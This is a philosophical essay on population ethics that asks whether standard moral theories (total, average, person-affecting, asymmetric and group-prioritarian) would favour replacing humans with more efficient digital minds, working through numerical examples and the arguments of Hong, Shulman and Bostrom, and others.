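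Some of these rankings depend on digital minds being happier than humans. Suppose they are no happier but need fewer resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, so that each unit supports 120 of them. The digital-only world then contains 12,000 lives at 1, and it still ranks first on the total view and on any prioritarian view that gives a life at 1 positive value. On the average and worst-off-first views, all three worlds tie. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 2, the human-only world now ranks first, at −100 against −12,000 for the digital-only world. This is a weak defence of humanity, because it again depends on counting human lives as bad for the world.

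### Humans who cost nothing

In all these comparisons, the humans use resources that could have gone to digital minds. The next table instead starts from the 1,000 digital minds and adds ten humans with a well-being of 1. In one case the humans use nothing that the digital minds need, and in the other they use ten units of resources that would have supported 100 digital minds.

| Theory | Digital-only | Ten humans added free | Ten humans at a cost of ten units |
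|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 100,010 | 90,010 |
| Average | 100 | 99.02 | 98.91 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 10,000 | 10,010 | 9,010 |
| Critical-level, *c* = 0.5 | 99,500 | 99,505 | 89,555 |
| Critical-level, *c* = 2 | 98,000 | 97,990 | 88,190 |
| Worst-off-first | 100 | 1 | 1 |

On the total view, the ten humans whose presence doesn't reduce digital welfare raise the total by 10 units, and the ten whose presence does reduce it lower the total by 9,990. The prioritarian view and the critical-level view with a low threshold also count the first group as an improvement and the second as a loss.

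On the average view, average welfare falls to about 99 whether or not the humans use resources. On the worst-off-first view, adding a single human who uses no resources reduces the value of the world from 100 to 1. Such humans have good lives and their existence makes nobody worse off, so many people will think something has gone wrong with the theory.

The average and critical-level views have a worse problem, which *Population Ethics* describes as the "sadistic conclusion". They can imply that adding miserable lives to a world is better than adding good ones. On the average view, adding one person with a well-being of −100 to the digital-only world lowers the average to 99.80, which is a smaller loss than adding ten happy humans would cause. On the critical-level view with a threshold of 2, adding the ten humans subtracts 10 from the value of the world, while adding one person with a well-being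 of −5 subtracts only 7.

Some philosophers avoid this by replacing the threshold with a critical range. A life above the range makes the world better and a life below it makes the world worse. If a life falls within the range, the worlds with and without it are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. With a range from 0 to 2, a digital world with ten free humans is incomparable to one without them. That seems easier to accept than the view that adding happy humans would make the world worse. But a critical range does not block Beneficent Replacement, because super-beneficiaries at a welfare level of 100 are so far above it that ten of them outweigh one human wherever in the range we put the threshold.

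### Equality

Humans would be by far the poorest group in a mixed world, so a world without them would be more equal. Egalitarianism can therefore favour the digital-only world, even though an egalitarian might expect to side with the humans.

Tarsney and Thomas give a formula that reduces a world's value when well-being is unequal. It subtracts α × *D* × *n* from total well-being, where *D* is the average gap in well-being between pairs of individuals, *n* is the number of individuals, and α, which lies between 0 and ½, sets how much inequality matters. In the half-and-half world, *D* is about 16.4 and *n* is 550, so *D* × *n* is 9,000. If α is ¼, the value of that world falls from 50,050 to 47,800. The human-only and digital-only worlds lose nothing, since everyone in each is equally well off. With the same α, the ten free humans would add 10 units of well-being to the digital world but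 raise its penalty by about 490. They would make that world worse even if α were 0.01.

Equality by itself does not favour digital minds over humans, since a hundred equally happy humans are as equal as a thousand equally happy digital minds. Egalitarian formulas penalise mixing very different levels of well-being, and efficiency then determines which uniform world is best. Enhancing humans until they were as happy as the digital minds would remove the inequality, but each human, using one unit of resources, would still displace ten equally happy digital minds.

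Forethought likewise observes that egalitarian views favour a world in which everyone lives the same excellent life, because it is perfectly equal. It also argues that, with fixed resources, nearly all existing axiologies favour a world containing only copies of whichever mind is most efficient, which is a narrower outcome than a digital-only world. A later section covers the general proof, which uses the Pareto and anonymity principles.

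### Variable-value views

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views, on which each additional life matters less as the population grows. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021) examines a simple version that multiplies average well-being by *n*^*p*, where *p* is between 0 and 1. The formula approaches the average view as *p* approaches 0 and the total view as *p* approaches 1. If *p* is ½, the human-only world has a value of 10, the half-and-half world about 2,134 and the digital-only world about 3,162. The value rises because every replacement raises both the average and the number of individuals.

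Adding ten humans to the digital-only world, without making the digital minds worse off, lowers its value from about 3,162 to about 3,147. In a large population with average well-being *A*, an extra life with well-being *w* changes the average by the fraction (*w*/*A* − 1)/*n* and increases *n*^*p* by the fraction *p*/*n*. The world improves only if the sum of these fractions is positive, which requires *w* to be greater than (1 − *p*)*A*. Adding a human with well-being 1 to a population of digital minds with well-being 100 therefore improves the world only if *p* is above 0.99.

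Spears and Stefánsson reason similarly about a professor in a rich country today. They assume that humanity will have a long and prosperous future, so most people who ever live will be better off than she is. For her existence not to make the world worse, *p* must be at least 0.67 if the average person is three times as well off as she is, and at least 0.80 if the average person is five times as well off. But high values of *p* bring back the Repugnant Conclusion, which variable-value theorists wanted to avoid. With *p* at 0.67, about 32 million people at welfare 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at welfare 100. With *p* at 0.80, 5.6 million are enough. At 0.99, the value needed for a free human not to make a world of super-beneficiaries worse, about 1.07 million are enough, compared with just over a million on the total view. A variable-value theorist therefore has to accept either that free,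 happy humans would make a digital world worse or that the total view is nearly right.

Other variable-value formulas limit how much population size can ever contribute to a world's value. Hong notes that on these views, too, adding humans makes the world worse once there are enough happy super-beneficiaries, even if the extra humans use no resources, because population size then matters very little and average welfare matters a great deal.

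Rank-discounted views can have the same difficulty. In one prominent version, the well-being of the *r*th-worst-off individual is multiplied by β^*r*, where β is slightly less than 1. Adding a person at the bottom moves everyone else up a rank, which reduces the weight on each of their lives. Spears and Stefánsson calculate that adding the professor to the present world population makes it worse unless β exceeds 0.99999995, even if the 182 million people above her are only very slightly better off. With β at that value, adding a free human with well-being 1 would still make the world worse if it already contained more than about 200,000 digital minds with well-being 100.

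### Everyone else who has ever lived

The average view is meant to cover everyone who ever lives, including animals, but the worlds compared so far have contained only humans and digital minds. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, on what they call extremely conservative assumptions, that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20. Most of these animals had short lives, so their average lifetime well-being is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative.

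This can reverse the average view's verdict on free humans. If the digital-only world also contains a million animals with a well-being of 0, the average is 0.09990, and adding ten free humans raises it to 0.09991. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that, given a large enough background population with an average well-being of *c*, the average view ranks worlds the same way as a critical-level view with threshold *c*. They prove the same for variable-value views whose weight on numbers has an upper limit. They also show that the egalitarian formula comes to resemble a prioritarian one. If the background animals are all at 0, the egalitarian formula gives each happy life positive value in proportion to its well-being, so free humans make the world better.

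But we don't know whether the animals outnumber the digital minds. Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 simulated lives. All the vertebrates in Earth's history would be negligible next to that many, so the overall average would be close to that of the digital minds, and free humans would again lower it. Alien civilisations could raise or lower the average.

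Average theories make the value of a happy human among digital minds depend on how many fish there have been, which is strange. An average theorist could avoid this by ignoring the past and considering only the lives that her choices might affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that she then gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who accept this restricted theory at different times can end up with an outcome that both rank below another they could have had.

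Another repair is to average well-being within each generation and add up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that the value of adding a life then still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant, which here would be the humans' digital contemporaries. A human born into a generation of super-beneficiaries would lower that generation's average, and so the sum.

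This doesn't change the ranking of the three original worlds. With background animals at 0, the digital-only world still has the highest average.

### Are the premises true?

The calculations assume constant returns, so the hundredth unit of resources adds as much to digital minds' well-being as the first. If returns diminish, a mixture of humans and digital minds can rank first even on the total view. This can happen, for example, if *y* units of resources give digital minds a total well-being of 12√*y* while humans still get 1 from each unit.

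| Units to digital minds | Digital well-being | Human well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 36 | 72 | 64 | 136 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The first unit of resources given to digital minds yields 12 units of welfare. Once they have 36 units of resources, one more yields only about 1 unit of welfare, which is no more than humans would get from it. Beyond that point, humans would get more welfare from the resources, so a total utilitarian should give humans the rest.

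For this to happen with *k* at 1,000, the yield from digital minds would have to fall a thousandfold before the resources ran out. Returns to a single mind could well diminish, because each further gain in speed takes more resources than the last, but a civilisation can build a second mind instead. A second, identical data centre should produce about as much well-being as the first, so copying ought to keep returns roughly constant until energy or good sites run short. Returns would fall much sooner if an exact copy of a happy life had less value than the original, but none of the formulas in this section includes that possibility.

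Giving resources to humans may also have diminishing returns. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a future in which humans get 0.01% of resources might be at least 90% as desirable to ordinary humans as one in which they get everything, because a technologically mature civilisation would be so rich. The first few units of resources given to humans might therefore do much more good than later ones. But the total view would favour giving humans even the first unit only if it did them at least as much good as it would do recipients who use resources a thousand times more efficiently.

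The argument also requires that humans and digital minds can both use every resource. If 5 of the 100 units were farmland that was useless for computing, the best world on the total view would have 950 digital minds and five humans, with a total welfare of 95,005. This reason to keep some humans would disappear if technology could turn the farmland into solar farms or server sites, and a civilisation capable of building super-beneficiaries could probably do that.

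Humans might also be useful. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view we should let humanity perish once we are "no longer instrumentally useful", which leaves open how useful we would need to be. In the 100-unit example, keeping one human forgoes 1,000 units of digital well-being and gains 1, so that human would have to raise the well-being of the remaining digital minds by slightly more than 1%. If the civilisation had 10,000 units instead of 100, the required increase would be only about 0.01%.

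Digital minds may be able to do all the work humans can do, using fewer resources. But some digital minds might still be glad that humans exist. Shulman and Bostrom discuss designing minds that support rights and privileges for humans. If such minds also fared better when humans did well, a mixed world could have the highest total welfare. A total utilitarian designer, however, could save the resources humans need by building minds that are just as happy without them. Humans would be safe only if the minds that were happiest for a given amount of resources happened to care about humans.

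Someone could instead reject transitivity, accepting each of Hong's replacements but denying that the last world is better than the first. But to claim that some mixture is better than the digital-only world, she would have to accept a cycle in which the mixture is worse than the next world, that world is worse than the one after it, and so on to the digital-only world, which is worse than the mixture. Every world in the sequence would then be worse than some other, so there would be no best one to choose. Rejecting transitivity also would not change the tables, because their formulas compare the first and last worlds directly. On the total view, 100,000 is more than 100 with or without a chain of replacements between them.

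Denying that all worlds are comparable would be less drastic. Spears and Stefánsson assume that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other, but acknowledge that some philosophers reject this. If swapping a human for ten super-beneficiaries gives a world incomparable with the old one, Beneficent Replacement is false and Hong's sequence cannot start. Strong person-affecting views have this result, because nobody in the old world is better off in the new one.

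## Do theories that favour existing people protect humanity?

When ten super-beneficiaries replace a human, it is hard to say who gains, because the human does not and the super-beneficiaries would otherwise never have existed. Many people think this matters. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) quotes the remark, says he shares the intuition behind it, and names it the "intuition of neutrality".

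Narveson argues that creating someone does not benefit them, because nobody exists beforehand to receive the life. Decades later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, he still holds this, but he also says that good lives are a good thing and that this gives us a reason to create them, though no general duty to do so. He thinks people may have as many children as they like, provided they do not significantly burden others. If the same rule covered digital minds, people could create them freely until the new minds' needs significantly burdened existing people.

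### Strong and weak views

Person-affecting views build on this intuition, and Hong distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for some person. On the weak version, this condition applies to only one important respect in which worlds can be better or worse, so a world that is better for nobody can still be better overall.

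Many philosophers prefer a weak view because of Parfit's non-identity problem. In Hong's version, a society can either conserve or exploit its environment. Its choice affects both which people are later born and how well they live.

| Policy | People alive now | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | never exist | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | never exist |

Conserving seems clearly right, but a strong view cannot count exploiting as worse, because it is worse for nobody. The people alive now gain from it, the people in group A would not have existed otherwise, and the people in group B never exist to lose anything. Climate policy has the same structure. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a carbon policy that would slightly harm each of the 8 billion people now alive and make life much better for the trillions who live two or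 more centuries from now. It would also change when and how people conceive children, so those trillions would be different people from those who would have lived without it. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a strict person-affecting ethic because it gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

A weak view can avoid this result. Exploiting is better for existing people, but conserving produces more total well-being and, if the groups are the same size, a higher average. These advantages can make conserving better overall.

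The same flexibility means that a weak view can still support Beneficent Replacement. Replacing a human with ten super-beneficiaries benefits nobody, so it does not improve the world in the person-affecting respect. But it raises total well-being by 999, and a weak view allows that increase to make the outcome better overall.

Giving existing people extra weight does not help much. Suppose we multiply their well-being by *m*, leave everyone else's as it is, and add up the results. To stop ten super-beneficiaries with a combined well-being of 1,000 from outweighing an existing human with a well-being of 1, *m* must be greater than 1,000. But in the conservation case, again with groups of equal size, exploiting raises existing people's well-being by 10 and lowers future well-being by 50, so conserving is better only if *m* is less than 5. No single weight can therefore both protect the existing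 human and favour conservation. This fits Arrhenius's general complaint in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*. He considers views that give more weight to people who exist in both outcomes, and argues that versions of the person-affecting principle either have counterintuitive implications of their own or are compatible with theories such as utilitarianism.

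### Why strong views leave the worlds unranked

Strong views do block Beneficent Replacement, but Hong argues that they can do this only by treating the populations as incomparable.

The first world in his replacement sequence, X₁, contains 100 humans. The second, X₂, contains 99 of those humans, exactly as well off as in X₁, and ten super-beneficiaries, one of whom is called Super Siri. X₂ is neither better nor worse than X₁, because no one is better or worse off in it. This may seem to imply that the two are equally good.

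But suppose X₂+ is the same as X₂ except that Super Siri has 100 times as much well-being. X₂+ is better than X₂, because Super Siri gains and nobody loses. If X₂ were exactly as good as X₁, X₂+ would also have to be better than X₁. On a strong view, X₂+ cannot be better than X₁, because Super Siri does not exist in X₁ and everyone who lives in both worlds is equally well off in both. So X₁ and X₂ are not equally good, and the only remaining possibility is that they are incomparable.

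This makes the efficiency ratio *k* irrelevant to the comparison. Even if Super Siri had a million times as much well-being, X₂+ would not be better than X₁. But the human world is not better than X₂ either. A defender of humanity who adopts a strong view can deny that a digital-only world would be best, but she cannot say that it would be a loss if such a world came about instead of one with humans.

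Hong concludes that any two different populations must be incomparable. The Super Siri argument does not quite show this, because it depends on the 99 humans being equally well off in both worlds. If the super-beneficiaries cured the humans' diseases, a strong view could rank X₂ above X₁ because X₂ would be better for those 99. Hong notes that the strong views he describes allow a new person to improve the world if everyone already there benefits.

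The argument also assumes that existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. Comparativists deny this. If a happy life is better for Super Siri than never existing, then creating her benefits her, and the strong view's condition no longer rules out Beneficent Replacement. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader gives two objections to comparativism. The first is that "better for her" is a relation between two lives, and if she never exists there is only one life to compare. The second is that a life nobody lives has no features, such as pleasures or achievements, that could make it better or worse than another. The strong view counts against a digital-only world only if objections like these succeed.

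### Bader's view and one-for-one replacement

Bader wants to keep utilitarianism's concern for total well-being without treating people as containers for it. On the usual total view, we should bring about happiness because it makes the world better. Bader objects that we should instead make people happy because this is good for them. Replacing humans because they produce less well-being per unit of resources looks like a clear example of what he objects to.

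His own theory is impartial. It ranks populations of the same size by total well-being, regardless of who is in them, and makes populations of different sizes incomparable. Since every replacement in Hong's sequence adds nine individuals, all the worlds in that sequence are incomparable with one another.

But this protects humans only from replacement by a larger or smaller number of digital minds. If a super-beneficiary with a well-being of 100 exists instead of a human with a well-being of 1, the population stays the same size and total well-being rises by 99, which is better according to Bader's theory. Repeating the swap 100 times gives a world of 100 digital minds that is better than the world of 100 humans and uses a tenth of the resources. It would be odd to defend humanity with a theory that ranks this replacement as better but doesn't rank replacement by a larger number of digital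 minds.

### People who exist and people who never will

Hong's sequence lists only who is in each population, so it leaves open whether a missing human was killed or never born. That difference should matter a great deal on person-affecting views.

Hong distinguishes the possibilities in a footnote, using three worlds. In the first, only Alice exists. In the second, Alice and Bob live together. In the third, someone kills Alice to produce Bob. Alice exists in all three, though her life is shorter in the third. If any difference in who ever exists makes worlds incomparable, the first world cannot be compared with either of the others, but the second and third can be compared with each other because both contain Alice and Bob.

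This implies that killing Alice to produce Bob is not worse than leaving her alone and never producing him, even though Alice loses most of her life. Few people attracted to person-affecting views would want that result. A more moderate strong view can avoid it by saying that a world is worse only if someone is worse off. Alice is worse off if she is killed, so killing her could make the world worse.

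The table compares four views across three ways digital minds might replace humans. It assumes that the digital minds are happy super-beneficiaries, that the weak view also values total well-being, and that gains and losses to different people can be added up.

| View | People kill existing humans to make digital minds | Existing humans live full lives, but the next generation is digital | Digital minds exist either way and take the humans' resources |
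|---|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | Worse | No better or worse | Better, because the digital minds gain more |
| All different populations are incomparable | Incomparable | Incomparable | Better |
| Bader's view | Incomparable if the numbers differ | Better if the numbers match, otherwise incomparable | Better |
| Weak view | Worse in one respect, but possibly better overall | Probably better overall | Better |

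The middle column covers the case where existing people do not mind what happens after they die. In that case, none of these views counts the absence of future humans as a loss. Hong argues more generally that if creating a happy super-beneficiary does not improve the world, then neither does creating a happy human, so a person-affecting theorist has no reason to prefer the human.

Theories that favour existing people give future humans little protection, even if we are sure that there will be some. Shulman and Bostrom note that creating super-beneficiaries would affect, in countless small ways, who meets whom and when they have children. The humans of a later century would therefore be different people from those who would have lived otherwise. If they were poor because digital minds had taken most of the resources, they could not complain that we had made them worse off, so long as their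 lives were worth living.

Existing people might still have a stake in humanity's future. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen report the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that many people's current activities have value for them only because later generations will continue them. A cancer researcher, for example, might find her work pointless if nobody would be alive to use it. If so, an end to human births could make existing people's lives worse, and even a strict person-affecting view would count that harm. But this would be only an indirect reason to have future humans, and digital successors who continued the same projects might serve just as well.

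### When the digital minds already exist

Even existing humans are less secure under these theories than they first appear. Shulman and Bostrom observe that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away". Giving super-beneficiaries resources then counts as making people happy, which Narveson favours in his slogan.

Suppose one human and one super-beneficiary already exist, and we have a unit of resources to give away. The human would gain 1 unit of well-being and the super-beneficiary 1,000. A person-affecting view that adds up gains and losses gives the resources to the super-beneficiary, as the total view does. The same reasoning applies to the next unit, and eventually to the resources the human needs to live. Digital minds can use extra hardware to run faster, so they would keep benefiting from more resources for a long time.

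Some person-affecting views do not add up gains across people. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention views on which we should minimise the strongest complaint, such as Parfit's principle that the best outcome is the one in which the greatest loser loses least. This would give humans some protection against digital minds that were merely more numerous. If the resources that keep one human alive could instead keep 120 equally happy digital minds alive, each digital mind would have a complaint as strong as the human's, and their greater number would make no difference. But if a super-beneficiary would lose 1,000 units so that a human could keep 1, the human would have a much weaker complaint.

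Ordinary welfare policy could have similar effects. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a universal basic income that also covers digital minds. If everyone got an equal payment, rapid copying of digital minds would drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. If payments were adjusted to give equal benefits, the money would go to those who are cheap to keep alive, and could buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

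What we should do on a person-affecting view therefore depends on whether super-beneficiaries already exist. Before they exist, the view implies that creating them has no value and may be wrong if existing people would lose out. Agar develops this worry into a case against creating posthumans. Once super-beneficiaries exist, the view may require us to give them nearly everything. Existing humans who accept it have a strong motive to prevent anyone from creating super-beneficiaries, but it gives them little protection if someone does.

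If a laboratory has decided to create a million digital minds next year, it is not obvious whether their interests already count. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a puzzle for theories on which the interests of future people count but those of merely possible people do not. While a person whose life would be bad is merely possible, her interests do not count, so one may decide to create her. Having decided, one must regard her as a future person whose interests count, so one ought not to create her. But if one changes one's mind, she becomes merely possible again, and one may again decide to create her. A laboratory's plans should not change the moral importance of its digital minds in this way.

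### Asymmetric views

The case of the bad life also shows that few people are neutral about creating every kind of person. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living.

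In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) tries to explain this by comparing procreation with promising. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. It is still wrong to make a promise that you know you will break. Frick thinks our reasons to give people well-being are similarly conditional on their existence, so we need not create people in order to make them happy, but we should not create people whom we cannot make happy enough.

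In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing even though a happy life is not better for them than never existing. He starts from a related asymmetry about early death and uses the idea of conditional goods.

Pummer argues in *Adding Happy People* that no such defence has succeeded so far. He thinks we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

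For digital minds, the asymmetry matters most if their lives could be very bad. Technology that makes extreme happiness easy to produce might do the same for extreme suffering. Shulman and Bostrom say that asymmetric views would require existing humans to make large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds with enormous negative welfare. The total view also counts this suffering but allows enough happy minds to outweigh it, whereas an asymmetric view that gives no positive weight to creating happy lives does not.

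The asymmetry does not clearly favour humans. Any large human generation will include some people whose lives are not worth living, and under the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating the generation at all. Nebel discusses the objection that, for this reason, his view opposes procreation too strongly. If engineers could reliably make digital minds that never suffered much, someone who accepts the asymmetry would have a weaker objection to a digital generation than to a human one. If nobody could guarantee this, she might prefer that neither generation existed.

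Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version of the asymmetry that they associate with the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Under this version, we have no duty to make the future as happy as possible, but we must ensure that its total well-being is above zero. Suppose a future will contain 5,000 units of misery that nobody can prevent. With *k* at 1,000, offsetting the misery would take 5,000 units of resources with happy humans, but only five with digital minds. We therefore have a reason to create super-beneficiaries until they have offset the misery, but we are not required to give them the remaining resources.

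### When existing people become digital

The digital minds discussed so far are new individuals. If they were uploads of people who are already alive, even a strong person-affecting view could rank a digital-only world first.

At Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy ratio of 120, the energy that would support someone for another 50 years could run her upload for 6,000 years. Uploading would give her much more good life if her life as an upload is good and the upload either is her or preserves whatever matters to her about surviving. If everybody uploads, the human-only and digital-only worlds contain the same people, and the digital-only world is better for all of them. There are then no different populations to compare, so the strong view no longer counts against a digital-only world.

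Gustafsson and Kosonen examine how much a person alive today could gain from such technologies. They define "prudential longtermism" about a person as the claim that our acts affect her expected well-being mainly through their effects more than 100 years from now.

Anti-ageing treatments would leave people biological. If people stopped ageing but still faced the 0.13% annual risk of death that Americans aged 30 had in 2019, their life expectancy would be about 770 years. Someone who had 50 years left without treatment, but a chance above 8% of getting a treatment that worked, would have more expected years of life after the next century than during it. Accidents and illness would still limit how long people lived. To live for a million years on average, someone would need an annual risk of death of one in a million.

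An upload could last much longer, but Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that its later years might matter less to the original person. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories and other mental connections. Suppose that each year a mind keeps a fraction *w* of its psychology from the year before, and that the value of a future year to the person now shrinks accordingly. If every year contains *u* units of well-being, an endless life is worth

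*uw* + *uw*² + *uw*³ + … = *uw*/(1 − *w*).

With *w* at 99%, this is 99 times *u*, so an endless life is worth no more to her now than 99 years that she would remember perfectly. Another 50 years in a human body, with the same rate of forgetting, would be worth about 39 such years. In this example, uploading makes her future about two and a half times as valuable to her. That is still a large gain, but far smaller than the 120-fold gain that energy use alone would suggest.

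Uploading might also preserve nothing that matters. If surviving requires keeping the same brain, as some philosophers believe, destroying someone's brain to make an upload is as bad for her as death. On a person-affecting view, moving to a digital-only world would then be wrong because it would kill everyone alive. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss Barry Dainton's suggestion that replacing a brain gradually with silicon parts could keep a single stream of consciousness going. That might reassure people who care about continuity of experience, but not those who think they need their original brains to survive.

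Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend maximising expected value when in doubt about whether uploading preserves what matters. If we ignore forgetting, someone with 50 years left should accept an upload lasting 6,000 years if it has more than a 1 in 120 chance of preserving what matters. If she would lose 1% of her psychology each year, the chance would have to be about 40%. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge the worry that such calculations can be fanatical, because a very unlikely but enormously valuable outcome can determine the result. People could also wait, since anti-ageing treatments might give them several hundred years to improve uploading or learn more about it.

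Copying also makes a difference. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that someone should prefer two uploads that each live for three years to one that lives for four, if all are equally happy. Adding a second upload that lives for one year should not make the four-year upload any less valuable to her. Shortening the first life by one year and lengthening the second by two then looks like an improvement, and it gives her two lives of three years.

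If this is right, an existing person could benefit almost without limit by having more copies made. On the person-affecting view, her copies would then count much as new people do on the total view, and it would be better to give the resources to copies even if their lives were barely worth living, provided there were enough of them. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses cases of people dividing to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that impersonal theories face or are less person-affecting than they seemed. Counting only one copy as the original person would stop the benefits from multiplying, but it is hard to see which copy that should be when all are connected to her in the same way.

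The prospect of long life also changes how much danger existing people should accept. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that longtermism based on the interests of people alive now would support taking more existential risk with AI than the usual kind does, since faster progress could bring life extension in time for them. As an invented example, suppose that developing AI slowly gives each person a 10% chance of living for 770 more years instead of 50. Developing it quickly raises the chance to 20% but adds a 5% risk that everyone dies at once. Expected remaining life is 122 years on the slow path and about 184 on the fast one. The fast path is therefore better on a view that counts only existing people, because that view ignores the humans who would never be born if everyone died.

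## Can priority for worse-off groups justify keeping humans?

Hong wants a theory on which a world that loses its humans is worse than one that keeps them, not merely incomparable to it. His proposal, group prioritarianism, applies prioritarianism to groups instead of individuals. A unit of well-being adds more value if it goes to a group with less total well-being.

### Fairness between groups

Hong starts from three cases. In the first, two equally qualified candidates for a job are equally well off and would gain equally from it, but one belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a historically marginalised one. Some people will think it does more good to give the job to the candidate from the marginalised group. On the total, average and prioritarian views, both choices are equally good, because the candidates are equally well off and would gain the same amount.

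The second case is a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year. The mall would give 1,000 humans, who are already much better off than the bears, 1 extra unit each per year, but no bears would survive. The mall would produce more total and average well-being, but it may still seem the worse choice.

In the third case, two groups are equally well off today, but one oppressed the other in the past, so the oppressed group has had much less well-being over its history. Hong suggests that moving some well-being to that group from the other might be an improvement, even if the total stays the same.

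Philosophers often use cases like these against welfarism, since diversity, biodiversity and justice all seem to matter in them. Hong replies that fairness between groups can explain all three without adding any value besides welfare. This seems only partly right. If bad harvests instead of oppression had made the second group poor, group prioritarianism would favour the transfer just as strongly, although nobody would owe reparations. And if polar bears' lives were miserable on the whole, many conservationists would still want to save the species, even though the bears' welfare would be no reason to save it.

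With two groups, Hong's formula is

value = *g*(total human well-being) + *g*(total digital well-being),

where *g* is an increasing, concave function, such as the square root. Ordinary prioritarians apply a function like this to each individual, so ten new super-beneficiaries make ten full contributions. Hong applies it once to each group's total. If the digital total is already enormous, ten more super-beneficiaries hardly change the value, and keeping one more human can be worth more. Beneficent Replacement then fails.

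The theory is welfarist only in the looser sense, because to rank two worlds we also need to know which welfare levels belong to which group. Hong therefore has to give up anonymity, the principle that only the pattern of welfare levels counts, not who has which level.

### How much would humans get?

Suppose again that a civilisation has 100 units of resources, each of which yields 1 unit of well-being in humans or 1,000 in digital minds. If humans get *x* units and *g* is the square root, the value of the world is

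√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)).

This is highest when digital minds get 1,000 times as many resources as humans, which leaves humans about 0.1% of the total. Hong points out that if *k* were 10,000, humans would get 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. But the match depends on that choice of *k* and function.

The best mixture, which gives humans 0.1% of resources, has a value of 316.39. The digital-only world has a value of 316.23, so losing every human lowers the value of the world by only about 0.05%. If humans had more than about 0.4% of resources, the digital-only world would be better than the mixture.

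Hong's own sequence of replacements begins with 100 humans, so the best mixture would contain a tenth of a human. Keeping one whole human gives a value of 315.64, which is less than the value of keeping none, so with the square root all 100 replacements are improvements. This happens because the numbers are small. With enough resources for 10 billion humans, the best mixture would have about 10 million humans and 100 billion super-beneficiaries. But losing those 10 million humans would still reduce the overall value very little.

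Hong also considers the natural logarithm, which is more concave and gives humans half of all resources. Since ln(1,000*w*) is ln(1,000) + ln(*w*), the efficiency ratio adds the same constant to every mixture and doesn't change the best split. Humans would get half even if digital minds were a million times as efficient.

The logarithm has the opposite fault to the square root. As a group's total well-being approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a world in which one group has a total of zero counts as infinitely bad, however well everyone else fares. Reducing the human total from 0.001 to 0.0001 would be as bad as reducing the digital total from 100,000 to 10,000. Neither function works for a group with more suffering than happiness, because negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm.

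Economists have a standard way to vary how much priority the worse off receive. As *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics covering humans and AI, explains, they often model prioritarianism with an "isoelastic" function, which has a single parameter for the strength of the priority. Applied to groups, this gives

*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

with the logarithm taking its place when *e* is 1. The square root corresponds to *e* = 0.5, apart from a constant factor that makes no difference. In the best mixture, the ratio of human to digital resources is *k*^(−(1 − *e*)/*e*). Hong doesn't give this result or the figures in the next table, which follow from his formula by ordinary calculus.

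| *e* | Humans' share if *k* is 1,000 | Total well-being if *k* is 1,000 | Humans' share if *k* is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 99,900 | 0.0001% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 90,918 | 1% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50,050 | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 3,162 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99% | 1,089 | 99.99% |

As digital minds become more efficient, humans get fewer resources if *e* is below 1. They get more if *e* is above 1, because digital minds need so few resources to reach a high total well-being. At *e* = 2, the best mixture produces about 97% less well-being than the civilisation could have produced.

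The humans' share therefore depends almost entirely on *e*, and the three cases don't settle its value. If humans have 10,000 units of well-being before anyone builds the mall, saving the polar bears is better even when *e* is only 0.2. At that value, with *k* at 1,000, humans get about a trillionth of all resources in the best mixture, so someone can agree with Hong about the bears and still think that humans should get practically nothing.

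### Which groups count?

The result also depends on how we divide individuals into groups. If each individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone belongs to a single group, it ranks worlds by total well-being. Both rank the digital-only world first, so Hong has to treat humans as one group and super-beneficiaries as another.

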